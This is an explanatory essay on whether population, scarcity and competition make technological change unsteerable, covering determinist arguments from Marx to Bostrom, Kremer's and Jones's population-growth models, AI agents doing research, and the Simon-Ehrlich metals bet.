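# Population, scarcity and competition as drivers of technology, and whether anyone can steer it

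## What does it mean to say that no one controls technological change?

Technological determinism is the family of views on which technology develops by its own logic and shapes the society that uses it. In one version, population growth, scarcity and competition determine which technologies appear, so no person, firm or government controls technological change. Philosophers, economists and historians have argued over parts of this claim since the nineteenth century. If the claim is true, a treaty against a dangerous technology is wasted effort, and an engineer who refuses to build something changes only who builds it.

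Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the clearest recent statement of the view that no one controls technological change in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay on the website of their company Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy. They hold that physical constraints and economic incentives have already largely settled where civilisation is going, so people will invent much the same things, in much the same order and manner, whatever anyone now chooses. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers slow the water but don't stop it reaching the valley floor, and reject the common picture of humanity as the captain of a ship.

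The essay later narrows this claim to technologies that bring quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. This excludes nuclear power, because coal, oil, gas and dams do the same job at a similar cost. It also excludes human cloning, at least so far, because a country that cloned people would wait decades or centuries for any competitive gain. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply three weeks later, points out the narrowing and objects that the narrower claim cannot fail, because whenever people do hold a technology back, a determinist can answer that its advantage was never decisive. The objection is fair if determinists judge the advantage afterwards. They could make the claim refutable by specifying beforehand how large the advantage must be, how soon it must arrive and how poor the substitutes must be.

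### The argument in steps

Behind the picture of the stream lies an argument with four premises:

1. Population, scarcity and the prospect of profit drive invention.
2. Nature settles which inventions are available and in what order they can come.
3. Anyone who abstains from a useful technology loses ground to competitors who adopt it.
4. No one can change the incentives or end the competition.

Therefore no one can steer the path.

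Barnett and colleagues support the claim about nature mostly with history, citing inventors who independently invented the same device and civilisations that converged without contact. They support the claim about competition by predicting that a nation that declined AI would soon fall far behind.

The premises show that no one controls technological change only when taken together. However strong the demand for new technology is, if many different inventions would satisfy it, the outcome depends on where people look. And even if nature offers only one path, a society can stop following it if stopping does the society no harm.

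People who say that no one controls technological change rely most on the claim that no one can change the incentives, but they usually defend that claim least. Incentives come partly from patent law, taxes, subsidies, military budgets and treaties, and people make all of these. If a parliament can change what inventors earn from one kind of machine, it can steer what they invent because they follow the money.

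"No one" is also ambiguous. A single firm may be unable to stop a technology that all firms and governments could stop by acting together. Similarly, each engineer may be right to say "If I don't build it, somebody else will," even if nobody would build it were all engineers to refuse. Barnett and colleagues make the stronger claim that humanity as a whole lacks control, and evidence that individuals are replaceable does not establish it.

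### Origins and effects, hard and soft

"Determinism" can mean that technology develops by its own logic, each step following from the steps before, or that a society's technology shapes its work, classes and politics. The first is a claim about origins and the second is a claim about effects, and neither implies the other. A society could choose its machines freely and still find that they changed how its people lived. Inventions could also arrive in an order that nobody chose, and different societies could use them in very different ways. The four premises are all claims about origins.

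In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) gives a strict version of the claim about technology's effects. It holds that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition for every other pattern in its life, and that technical change is the single most important source of social change. He adds that very few thinkers have been willing to hold the claim in this form.

Both claims come in hard and soft versions. In the hard version, the outcome is the same whatever people want or decide. In the soft version, the technical situation strongly favours one outcome, but laws, prices and customs also affect the result. A soft determinist about origins can think that the steam engine was very likely to appear in an industrialising Europe, and also that different laws would have changed when it appeared.

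### Inevitable, predictable, uncontrolled, unintended

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from sliding between these four words.

An event is inevitable if it would happen whatever anyone did. The physicist Werner Heisenberg thought of the discovery of nuclear fission more or less in this way. By his own later account, which Winner retells, he told fellow German scientists in Allied captivity in 1945 that if Otto Hahn had not discovered fission, Fermi or Joliot might have done so a few years later.

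An event is predictable if someone can know of it in advance, whether or not anyone controls it. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives the example of a traveller. An hour into her journey, we may not know where she is, but we can predict that she will have arrived after five hours. We can predict this because she has decided where to go and has the means of getting there. A reliable forecast of a technology is therefore not evidence that people lack control over it, because the forecast may rest on their plans.

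A process can be uncontrolled, meaning that nobody is directing it, even when people could control it. Winner mentions the rising noise of cities, which people could have foreseen and limited before it became a danger to health, but did not.

A result is unintended if nobody aimed at it, even when every act that led to it was deliberate. Winner illustrates this with Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in the Sevettijärvi region of Finland. In the 1960s they replaced skis and dog sleds with snowmobiles, which made herding faster. They could now do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept people and animals in close contact, and tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the stampedes strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run the machines, sold their animals and left herding,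 and a highly egalitarian society quickly became unequal. The Skolts chose the snowmobile without intending these results, and the case does not support the idea that they could not have refused it.

### What there is to steer

Steering a technology means deliberately changing whether anyone develops it, when they develop it, what form it takes, or how people use it. The claim that steering is impossible can be true for only some of these.

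J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the American atomic bomb laboratory during the war, distinguished between developing a weapon and using it at his security hearing in 1954. The board asked whether his qualms about the hydrogen bomb had grown as the weapon became feasible. In a reply that Winner quotes, Oppenheimer set aside the question of use and said that the opposite was true of development. Once he saw how to make the bomb, it was clear to him that one had to make it, and the only remaining problem was what to do about such bombs once one had them. He said the 1949 programme was so tortured that one could argue against wanting the bomb at all, but the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that." For Oppenheimer, then, the design settled whether to build the bomb but left its use undecided.

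Barnett and colleagues also distinguish between what people can and cannot control, though they give this less prominence than their metaphor of the stream. They write that people cannot give up a transformative technology altogether, but may be able to delay it or regulate its use. They are firm that people will build machines that replace workers, whether or not anyone would prefer tools that assist them. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and help accelerate the inevitable. This is consistent enough, since an inevitable technology can still arrive sooner. But if people can speed it up, they can presumably also delay it, and the essay sets no general limit on how long.

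Timing matters most when it matters which of two technologies comes first. Drago observes that nothing in principle forces tools for attacking computer systems to come before tools for defending them. Both may be bound to exist eventually, but the damage done before the second arrives could depend a great deal on which came first.

### From Marx to the completion conjecture

Histories of these ideas usually start with Marx's remark in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that the hand-mill gives you the society of the feudal lord, and the steam-mill that of the industrial capitalist. Marx is describing the effects of the mills, and he doesn't explain here why anyone built a steam-mill. Nor does he treat people as controlled by machines. In the surrounding passage, he criticises the socialist Proudhon for treating economic categories as eternal principles, and insists that people produce their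 social relations just as they produce cloth.

Before asking what the steam-mill did to society, Heilbroner (1967) asked in *Do Machines Make History?* whether the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill. Heilbroner thought it did, and wrote of "one and only one grand avenue of advance" in the technical conquest of nature. The essay gives three signs of this. First, inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. Second, technology makes few leaps. For example, nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to draw power from the atom in 1700. Third, scientists seem able to predict, in general terms, what technology will be able to do twenty-five or even fifty years ahead.

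Two deeper constraints are supposed to explain the pattern. Technology cannot get far ahead of what people know, or ahead of what they can make. A steam engine requires some knowledge of steam, but also large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, and Watt and Boulton had great trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. Hero of Alexandria had built a steam device in antiquity as an expensive toy. To turn such a toy into an industry, many other trades must be able to adapt their products to it. That requires specialised firms, which need a large stock of capital that a society accumulates slowly.

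The constraints are more convincing than the conclusion. They show that some sequences are impossible, but many others may still be possible. Lens grinding had to precede both the telescope and the microscope, but it did not determine which of them would come first. The evidence from prediction is weaker still, for the reason the traveller illustrates. Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies of the question and claimed only a plausible case that deserved investigation.

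The essay also qualifies its own thesis in ways that weaken the idea of an unsteerable path, perhaps more than Heilbroner intended. Invention is a social activity, which some societies pursue and others do not, and its direction responds to rewards. Manufacture with interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, but failed to take root in either country because government interest or market demand was lacking. It succeeded in America because of government support, high wages and the absence of guild traditions. A new machine must also suit existing conditions, so labour-saving equipment finds few buyers where labour is cheap. Heilbroner settles for what William James called "soft determinism" about the effects of technology, since a machine's design reflects the social relations of work as much as it shapes them.

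The end of the essay bears most directly on control. Heilbroner argues there that determinism is the problem of a particular epoch, in which market societies have released the forces of technical change while the agencies that might guide them are still rudimentary. On this view, people lack control because they haven't yet built adequate institutions, which they can do. This contradicts the fourth premise, although the essay accepts much of the second.

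Many historians go further. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection that reprints Heilbroner's essay, reports that those who have studied the origins of technologies closely generally find them to be social products, open to democratic control. But the fact that people made many decisions along the way does not by itself show that different decisions would have changed the long-run outcome.

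The French sociologist Jacques Ellul had already built a theory around that reply. *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1964), first published in French in 1954, is about "technique", his term for all rational, efficient methods in every field, from machinery to propaganda. He calls it vanity to pretend that anyone can check or guide the technical world now coming into being. As Winner explains the argument, Ellul accepts that governments choose which research to fund but denies that such choices matter to technique as a whole. In Ellul's view, any particular technique may meet an obstacle, but each advance makes others possible, as the internal combustion engine did for the car and the submarine. Sooner or later, some competent person will combine the existing advances into a new one.

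Winner finds that this self-driven growth depends on three conditions: people everywhere want innovations, every technical field has organised systems for producing them, and there is a stock of existing techniques to recombine. These are facts about the modern world that could have been otherwise, so even Ellul's necessity is conditional. Winner adds that Ellul describes knowledge as accumulating smoothly, whereas historians of science find conflict and changes of direction, and that he does not distinguish what happens in the laboratory from what happens when people put a discovery to work. Ellul's argument may also be circular, because he decides at the outset to study society at a level where individual acts are not visible, and then reports that they have no influence.

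Winner suggests that "determinism" may be the wrong word and "technological drift" a better one. Innovation moves in many directions at once toward uncertain destinations, and modern societies have mostly agreed not to ask about the results too early because they expect the surprises to be good on the whole. He calls this a voluntary determinism. Barnett and colleagues also hold that no one is in control, but they think this is because the destination is fixed. Winner thinks the destination is not settled, in which case a little steering might change a great deal.

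Bostrom, a philosopher, gives the most careful version of the view that where technology ends up is already settled. Under his Technological Completion Conjecture, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". He reasons that even a capability nobody funds will eventually turn up by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding will make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

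Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even though research in general continues. The second case is permanent restraint, so anyone who believes that humanity can renounce a technology for good must reject the conjecture, and must explain how the renunciation would last as the technology became cheaper and easier to build. The conjecture also applies only if research continues, which is a real condition because extinction and collapse are among the futures Bostrom considers.

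The conjecture leaves nearly everything else open. It concerns capabilities rather than particular devices, so different routes could lead to the same one. It allows funding to bring some capabilities forward, and Bostrom says the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and customs, on individual choices and on chance. It does not imply that a capability will be used once obtained. It also sets no date, so it is consistent with a world building a given machine next year or after three centuries of preparation.

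## Does a larger population produce more technology?

The argument that no one can steer technology starts with the forces thought to drive invention. Economists have studied one of these, population, for more than two centuries, and they disagree about the direction of its influence.

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued that technology limits population because people multiply until food runs short. A better plough relieves the shortage for a while, but the extra food feeds extra children, and income per person sinks back to its old level. An economy that behaves this way is called Malthusian. Malthus's theory explains how inventions affect population, but not where they come from.

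Ester Boserup, a Danish economist, reversed the causation in 1965, arguing that population growth drives changes in farming methods. Farmers with plenty of land let fields lie fallow for years between crops because that takes the least work. As their numbers grow, they run out of land to rest, so they shorten the fallow and turn to ploughing, manuring and irrigation, which take more labour but yield more food per hectare. *Population and Technology* (Birchenall, 2007) divides the debate into pessimists and optimists, with Boserup among the optimists because she saw a dense population as a blessing.

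The economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon argued that a larger population produces more inventors, even without crowding, because every person is a potential inventor. Kuznets added that people in large populations can specialise more and exchange ideas more often, and pointed to the concentration of innovation in cities. The title of Simon's book on the subject, *The Ultimate Resource*, refers to people.

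The "more minds" argument works because ideas are nonrival, which means one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for anyone else. Inventing the wheel takes the same effort whether a hundred people use it or a billion. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of those ideas.

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer objects that if hardship makes people innovate, as Boserup argues, people should try less hard as they grow richer, and invention should slow down. But over most of history, income and the rate of technical change have risen together. This objection is strong for the last two or three centuries but weaker for earlier times. Kremer himself makes the Malthusian assumption that income hardly rose then, which means the pressure on Boserup's farmers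 never eased. Her account still explains fairly well why peasants take up laborious methods, but it is a poor theory of modern invention.

### Kremer's model

Kremer combines Malthus with Kuznets and Simon. Let output Y depend on the level of technology A, the number of people p and the area of land T:

Y = A p^α T^(1−α)

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and two-thirds is a reasonable value. Since the amount of land doesn't change, Kremer sets T equal to 1. Each additional person then adds less output than the one before, because more people are working the same fields. Dividing by p gives income per person:

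y = A / p^(1−α)

Next comes Malthus. Above some level of income the population grows, and below it the population shrinks. If this happens quickly, income stays at that level, and every improvement in technology goes into numbers instead of living standards. For y to stay constant, p^(1−α) must grow exactly as fast as A, which means that

growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) / (1−α)

If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Wage records lend some support to the assumption that income stays constant. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) cites a finding that the real wage in England was nearly the same in 1800 as in 1300.

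Then come Kuznets and Simon. Let g stand for research productivity per person:

growth rate of A = g p

Putting the two together,

growth rate of p = g p / (1−α)

So the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, which makes growth much faster than exponential. Exponential growth doubles a population at equal intervals, but here the growth rate doubles whenever the population does, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Taken literally, the equation gives an infinite population at a finite date. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve in 1960 and put the date at Friday, 13 November 2026, which Kremer remarks was presumably in jest. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), their curve was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and the actual population began to fall below it around 1993.

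Kremer tests the equation on estimates of world population going back a million years. In his basic regression, annual growth rises by 0.524 percentage points for every billion people, and the intercept is close to zero, as the model requires. Multiplying that figure by the population in some rows of his table gives the predictions below.

| Year | Population (millions) | Predicted growth per year | Recorded growth until the next date |
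|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.002% | 0.0045% |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.003% | 0.034% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.03% | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1200 | 360 | 0.19% | 0% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.32% | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33% | 1.81% |

From 1500 to 1900, predicted and recorded growth match very closely. The Mongol invasions explain the zero growth recorded for the thirteenth century. The fit for the ancient rows is worse than it looks, because recorded growth after 5000 BC is more than ten times the prediction. But that error is only 0.03 percentage points, so the ancient rows have little effect on a regression in which modern growth rates reach 2%.

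The equation applies to the whole population that shares ideas, so it doesn't imply that populous countries will be inventive or rich. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but used technology from all over the world. He also allows that poverty may make people less inventive, as the low research output of India and China at the time suggested. If so, a sudden rise in births could reduce invention by making everyone poorer. If land's share of output is one-third, this happens only if each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income.

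### The population figures

All population estimates for dates before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology. Kremer's figures for the earliest dates come from Edward Deevey, who, Birchenall points out, assumed that humans had steadily spread over more land and lived on it more densely. Together, those two assumptions guarantee that the estimates show accelerating growth.

Birchenall also tries leaving out the modern data and finds no strong relationship between population and its growth up to 1400. A curve fitted to the data up to 1500 forecasts fewer than a billion people in 2000. Three constant growth rates also fit the whole record very well: 0.0004% a year until 10,000 years ago, 0.05% until 300 years ago and 0.7% since.

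Kremer has partial answers. Random errors would work against him, because undercounting the population at one date makes the growth that follows look too fast for so small a population. Average growth also rose before industry, from under 0.00073% a year before 10,000 BC to 0.037% between then and AD 1, and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. Better data probably wouldn't overturn that rise. But Kremer also needs growth to have risen with the size of the population, and it could instead have jumped when people took up farming and again when they built factories, without tracking population size in between.

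### Five regions and a rising sea

Kremer's other test compares isolated regions, so it doesn't require a long series of estimates. Around 10,000 BC, the polar ice melted and the sea flooded the land bridges, which nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island near Tasmania. If all five regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors, so their technology should have advanced faster.

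Among regions long separated by sea, those with more land had more advanced technology by 1500. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. The people of mainland Australia were hunters and gatherers, and the Tasmanians lacked even some mainland tools, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If the order were random, the chance of the first four regions ranking by land area would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. Population density also followed land area in the three largest regions, with 4.85 people per square kilometre in the Old World, 0.36 in the Americas and 0.026 in Australia.

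These odds compare Kremer's explanation with pure luck, but a more serious rival is some other factor that increases with land area. With only five cases, any such factor would give the same ranking. Birchenall, following the geographer Jared Diamond, notes that Eurasia had more animals and plants suited to farming, so it might have led even without a larger population.

The Tasmanian case is also weaker than it seems. Estimates of the island's density run from 0.018 to 0.074, a range that includes the Australian figure, though Kremer reasonably answers that much of Australia is desert. He says the Tasmanians could not make fire, but some anthropologists dispute this because early European visitors left conflicting accounts. Archaeological evidence does show that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later stopped. Technology never declines in Kremer's basic model, so to explain such losses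 he has to add a rate at which people lose knowledge. He thinks these losses matter little for the world as a whole.

Kremer then tries to predict the densities themselves. He sets research productivity so that the model matches the Old World's density in 1500. The model then predicts about 0.03 for Australia and Tasmania, which is roughly right, but 0.056 for the Americas, less than a sixth of the actual figure. The productivity he needs is also about six times what his population regression suggests. He acknowledges that the exercise is crude and lists possible reasons for the gap.

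Birchenall offers sub-Saharan Africa as a counterexample. Genetic diversity tends to be higher in populations that have been large for a long time, and it is highest there. One estimate he cites puts 73% of people in sub-Saharan Africa before farming began, 18% in Europe and 9% in East Asia. Yet by his account Africans took up farming later than people elsewhere, and by 1500 had built fewer cities than the peoples of the Americas. The genetic evidence is indirect, since diversity also reflects the age of a population and how often local groups died out. Kremer could also reply that Africa belongs with the rest of the Old World, where he counts it, because ideas crossed the Sahara. But that is hard to reconcile with his explanation of why his model fits the Americas so badly, in which he calls contact across the Sahara extremely limited.

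*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) explains the same history without counting inventors. In the model, people make new goods by modifying or combining old ones, as they combined gliders with engines to make aeroplanes. Ten goods give 210 possible combinations of four, and a hundred goods give almost four million. If a small, constant fraction of combinations proves useful, very few new goods appear for millennia, and then a great many appear in a short time. Koppl and colleagues conclude that takeoff was certain to come eventually, even where rulers seized what inventors made, because seizure only lowers that fraction.

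This produces the same hockey-stick curve as Kremer's model, so the curve can't be used to choose between them. The isolated regions favour Kremer, because they all began with much the same goods, and Koppl and colleagues would need another reason for Australia to lag. Recent growth is also a problem for them. Once there are many goods, combinations of four far outnumber all the others, so the number of new goods rises with roughly the fourth power of the number of existing ones. Kremer had already rejected feedback this strong, because it implies that technology's growth rate should have risen eightfold when its level doubled after the Second World War, and nothing like that happened.

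### After 1960

World population growth peaked in the 1960s at about 2% a year. By the 1980s it had fallen to 1.8%, though the population was nearly 50% larger.

Kremer's fuller model allows for the break after 1960. Population can grow only so fast, so technology eventually outruns it and income rises. Richer parents then choose to have fewer children. The break therefore contradicts Malthus but not the "more minds" argument. It also weakens Kremer's evidence, because once better technology no longer leads people to have more children, population growth is a poor measure of how fast technology is improving.

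Researchers have to use productivity figures to measure technological progress instead, and these don't fit the simple model. World population more than doubled between 1950 and 1990, so technology should have been improving more than twice as fast in 1990 as in 1950, but productivity growth stayed level or fell.

The economist Charles Jones proposed a repair in 1992. Kremer had assumed that doubling the stock of ideas also doubles what each inventor can add to it. Jones let older ideas help less than proportionally:

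new ideas per year = g p A^φ, with φ below 1

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, g p / A^(1−φ). It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If population grows at rate n, then (1−φ) times the growth rate of technology must equal n, so

long-run growth rate of technology = n / (1−φ)

If φ is one-half and the population grows by 1% a year, technology improves by 2% a year. If the population then stops growing, people keep having ideas, but each new one is a smaller fraction of what they already know. By the time technology has improved fourfold, its growth has slowed to 1% a year.

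Jones's revision changes what a government can achieve by encouraging research. In Kremer's simple version, making everyone twice as inventive permanently doubles the growth rate. In Jones's version, it raises growth for a while, after which growth gradually returns to n / (1−φ). With the numbers above, technology ends up four times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, so at 2% growth it reaches each level about seventy years sooner.

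### Was the Industrial Revolution bound to happen?

In his 1999 paper, Jones asks how much of the acceleration came from population. He adds to the model the share of output paid to inventors, which is also the share of workers who look for new ideas. This share depends on institutions such as patents, prizes, royal patronage and secure property rights in general. Secure property rights matter because a patent is worth little where anyone can seize the proceeds.

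In Jones's simulation, the number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century. This increase comes from multiplying a factor of 108 for a larger population, 245 for better rewards for inventors, and only 4 for the help that older ideas give to new ones. Up to 1900, population and rewards contribute about equally, with factors of 38 and 39, and rewards become more important only in the twentieth century.

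If that is right, the largest influence on invention is one that legislatures can change. But Jones didn't measure the factor of 245. He assumed that inventors received 5% of output in the twentieth century, and for earlier periods he worked out what share would make the simulated population match the historical one. That share is zero from 500 BC to AD 600, so his simulation produces no new ideas for eleven centuries, although Euclid wrote his geometry and the Chinese learned to make paper in that period. The factor of 245 reflects everything that population and older ideas can't explain, which may include schooling and organised science as well as property rights.

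Jones separates *an* industrial revolution from *the* Industrial Revolution. In his model, living standards eventually take off even with a small, constant reward for inventors, for the range of values he considers. Something like an industrial revolution was therefore inevitable, but its date depended on how well inventors were rewarded. If rewards had stayed at their nineteenth-century level, it would have come more than 300 years later. Even an eventual takeoff requires ideas to come fast enough to overcome the diminishing returns from a fixed amount of land. Otherwise technology and population keep growing, but people never get richer.

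### When population falls

The "more minds" argument also implies that invention slows when the population falls. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, observes that in Kremer's model, a disaster that shrinks the population slows invention to about its pace when the population was last that small.

Low birth rates could do the same without a disaster. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) gives United Nations figures of 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China, 1.4 for Japan and 1.3 for Italy and Spain. Growth economists had mostly ignored the possibility of decline. Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business that their models typically assumed a constant or growing population.

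Suppose that income is now growing by 1% a year and population falls by 1% a year. In the simple model, the growth rate of income is proportional to population, so it also shrinks by 1% a year. Gains that shrink like this add up to a finite total even if they go on forever, so income levels off at about 2.7 times today's level. If ideas are also getting harder to find, at the rate that recent case studies suggest, income levels off only 60–90% above today's level. Living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes, which Jones calls the Empty Planet result. If population instead stays constant, living standards keep rising without limit, though ever more slowly.

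The 1% annual fall is an assumption, and demographers expect a much slower decline this century. Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) reports a United Nations projection that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, a decline of less than 0.1% a year. If population fell by 0.1% a year, Jones's less favourable formula would put the ceiling at roughly three to five times today's income. The world could also employ a larger share of its people in research, but that would only postpone the problem because the share can't exceed 100%. An ageing workforce also gives firms a reason to build robots.

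In the version of Jones's model where people choose how many children to have, the timing of policy can permanently change where the economy ends up, so the outcome is not inevitable. A society that adopts the best policy early enough can keep both population and income growing. If it waits too long, even the best policy available leads to the empty planet.

### When the researchers are machines

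The algebra still holds if p includes AI systems as well as people. If AI systems can do research, the number of researchers no longer depends on births, and Kremer's feedback could start again. Better technology would pay for more machines, which would invent better technology. With φ at one-half, if the research workforce of people and machines grew by 10% a year, technology would eventually improve by 20% a year.

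OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's September report of the same title had already stated the company's aim of safely building an automated AI researcher.

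These numbers are hard to convert into a value of p. The news site Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) that each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. If an hour of agent labour were worth an hour of a researcher's, OpenAI's research staff would in effect have multiplied within months. But the researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For its successor in November, some researchers described working out ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, and one credited the assistant with key insights. OpenAI also warns that part of the rise in completed tasks may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

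The agents' abilities are also uneven. OpenAI puts their success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Research is a chain of tasks, so the slowest ones limit its overall speed. If machines did three-quarters of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only four times as fast. For growth to keep accelerating, machines would have to take over nearly all of the remaining work, including deciding what is worth trying. Infobae reports that one OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long, while others complained that the agents lacked research taste.

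### Pace and direction

All the growth models represent technology as a single number, A, which measures how much people can produce with a given amount of labour and land. A society could reach the same A with coal or with water power, and with tools that help workers or with machines that replace them. Kremer's equation doesn't predict which. It also doesn't explain why isolated peoples on both sides of the Atlantic came to farm and build cities, though it implies that the side with more people would do so first.

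The models also don't show who, if anyone, controls technology. Kremer assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and that nobody chooses what to look for. This is a sensible simplification for a million years of history, but because he assumed from the start that nobody steers technology, a good fit to the population figures can't count as evidence that nobody does. When models do include institutions, such as the rewards for inventors in Jones's, those institutions change the date of the takeoff by centuries.

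Kremer does notice one obstacle to controlling the pace of invention. Everyone can use an idea wherever it came from, so each country does best to let others pay to raise and train inventors. The world as a whole might want faster or slower invention even though no single country has much reason to pay for the change.

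## Do resource shortages bring forth the inventions that end them?

Scarcity might explain what people invent, whereas growth models explain only how fast they invent. When a resource runs short, its price rises, and anyone who finds more of it, replaces it or gets by with less can make money. If this always worked, inventors would turn to whatever had run short and end the shortage, so nobody would need to choose a direction for invention.

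### The price of a shrinking stock

The American economist Harold Hotelling worked out in 1931 how the price of an exhaustible resource should behave. The owner of a copper mine can dig up a tonne today, sell it and put the profit in the bank, or leave it in the ground to sell later. If the owner expects the profit on a tonne to grow more slowly than money in the bank, digging now pays better. If it will grow faster, waiting pays better. Other owners make the same comparison, and their selling or waiting moves today's price until both choices pay equally. The net price, which is the market price minus the cost of extraction, therefore rises at the rate of interest r:

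net price after t years = net price today × (1 + r)^t

At 5% interest, a net price of 100 rises to about 163 after ten years. If extraction costs a steady 40, the market price rises from 140 to about 203.

Now suppose that anyone can make a substitute for 240. Nobody will pay more than that for the resource, so its net price can't go above 200, which it reaches after about fourteen years. Owners plan to have sold everything by then. If someone finds a way to make the substitute for 190, the highest possible net price drops to 150. A net price starting at 100 would get there in a little over eight years, with some of the resource still unsold, so owners sell faster and today's price falls, possibly before anyone has used the substitute. This is a problem for the idea that scarcity brings forth inventions, because the more confidently owners expect a substitute, the less the price rises and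 the less its inventor can earn.

Prices have not obviously followed the rule. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) finds that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals are not much different from those of 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. It also cites research that found no long-term trend in mineral prices since 1840. Under the rule, a net price would multiply by almost 11 over 120 years at 2% interest, and by about 350 at 5%.

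Flat market prices don't quite refute Hotelling, whose rule is about net prices, after extraction costs. If the net price was 5% of the market price in 1900 and grew by 2% a year, it would still be only about half of the 1900 market price in 2020, and cheaper extraction could have hidden the rise. Cheaper extraction could not have hidden growth of 5% a year, which would have brought the net price alone to 17 times the 1900 market price. The simple rule explains well how an owner should reason, but it forecasts metal prices badly because it assumes a known stock and unchanging methods, while prospectors keep finding deposits and engineers keep learning to work poorer ore.

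### A bet on five metals

*The Limits to Growth*, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote for the Club of Rome in 1972, gave much less weight to such discoveries. The team built a computer model in which population, industry, food, pollution and resources affect one another. In the model, as the best ores run out, industry has to put more of its machinery into extraction, which leaves less for replacing worn-out machines. Industrial output eventually falls, and food production falls with it because farms depend on industrial supplies. The team expected growth to end within a hundred years if existing trends continued.

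Larger reserves help surprisingly little when use keeps growing. A stock that would last 100 years at today's rate of use lasts about 41 years if use grows by 4% a year. A stock five times as large lasts about 78 years.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) contrasts this prediction with the fall in the world's death rate, from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, and in the share of people in developing countries who were undernourished, from 37% around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024.

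The economist Julian Simon, who counted every person as a potential inventor, thought shortages would correct themselves. According to Human Progress' *Luck or Insight*, he expected people to respond to a price spike by consuming less, looking for new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling. In a passage quoted in The Daily Omnivore's *Simon–Ehrlich Wager* (2013), he argued that prices would end up lower than before the shortage, so people would be better off for having had the problem.

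Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on it. Ehrlich accepted with two other scientists, John Holdren and John Harte, and they chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On 6 October 1980 the two sides signed a contract for $1,000, with $200 on each metal. Simon would pay the difference if the same amounts of metal cost more in September 1990 than in September 1980, after inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

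World population grew by 800 million during the bet (Marketplace, 2025), yet all five metals became cheaper. Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, copper by around 20%, and nickel and chromium only slightly. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The basket's real price fell by 36%, according to Human Progress. The cheque was for more than 36% of $1,000, probably because it was in 1990 dollars, which bought much less than 1980 dollars.

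The two largest price falls in the bet, in tin and tungsten, had little to do with invention. The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* explains that an international body had been buying tin to keep the price up and went bust in 1985. It attributes the fall in tungsten to a flood of material from China and the collapsing Soviet Union, although the Soviet Union did not dissolve until more than a year after the bet ended. The institute defends Simon by arguing that cartels regularly fail and new suppliers regularly appear, so he was betting on something more dependable than luck. That is reasonable, but it makes the bet a test of markets in general rather than of inventors.

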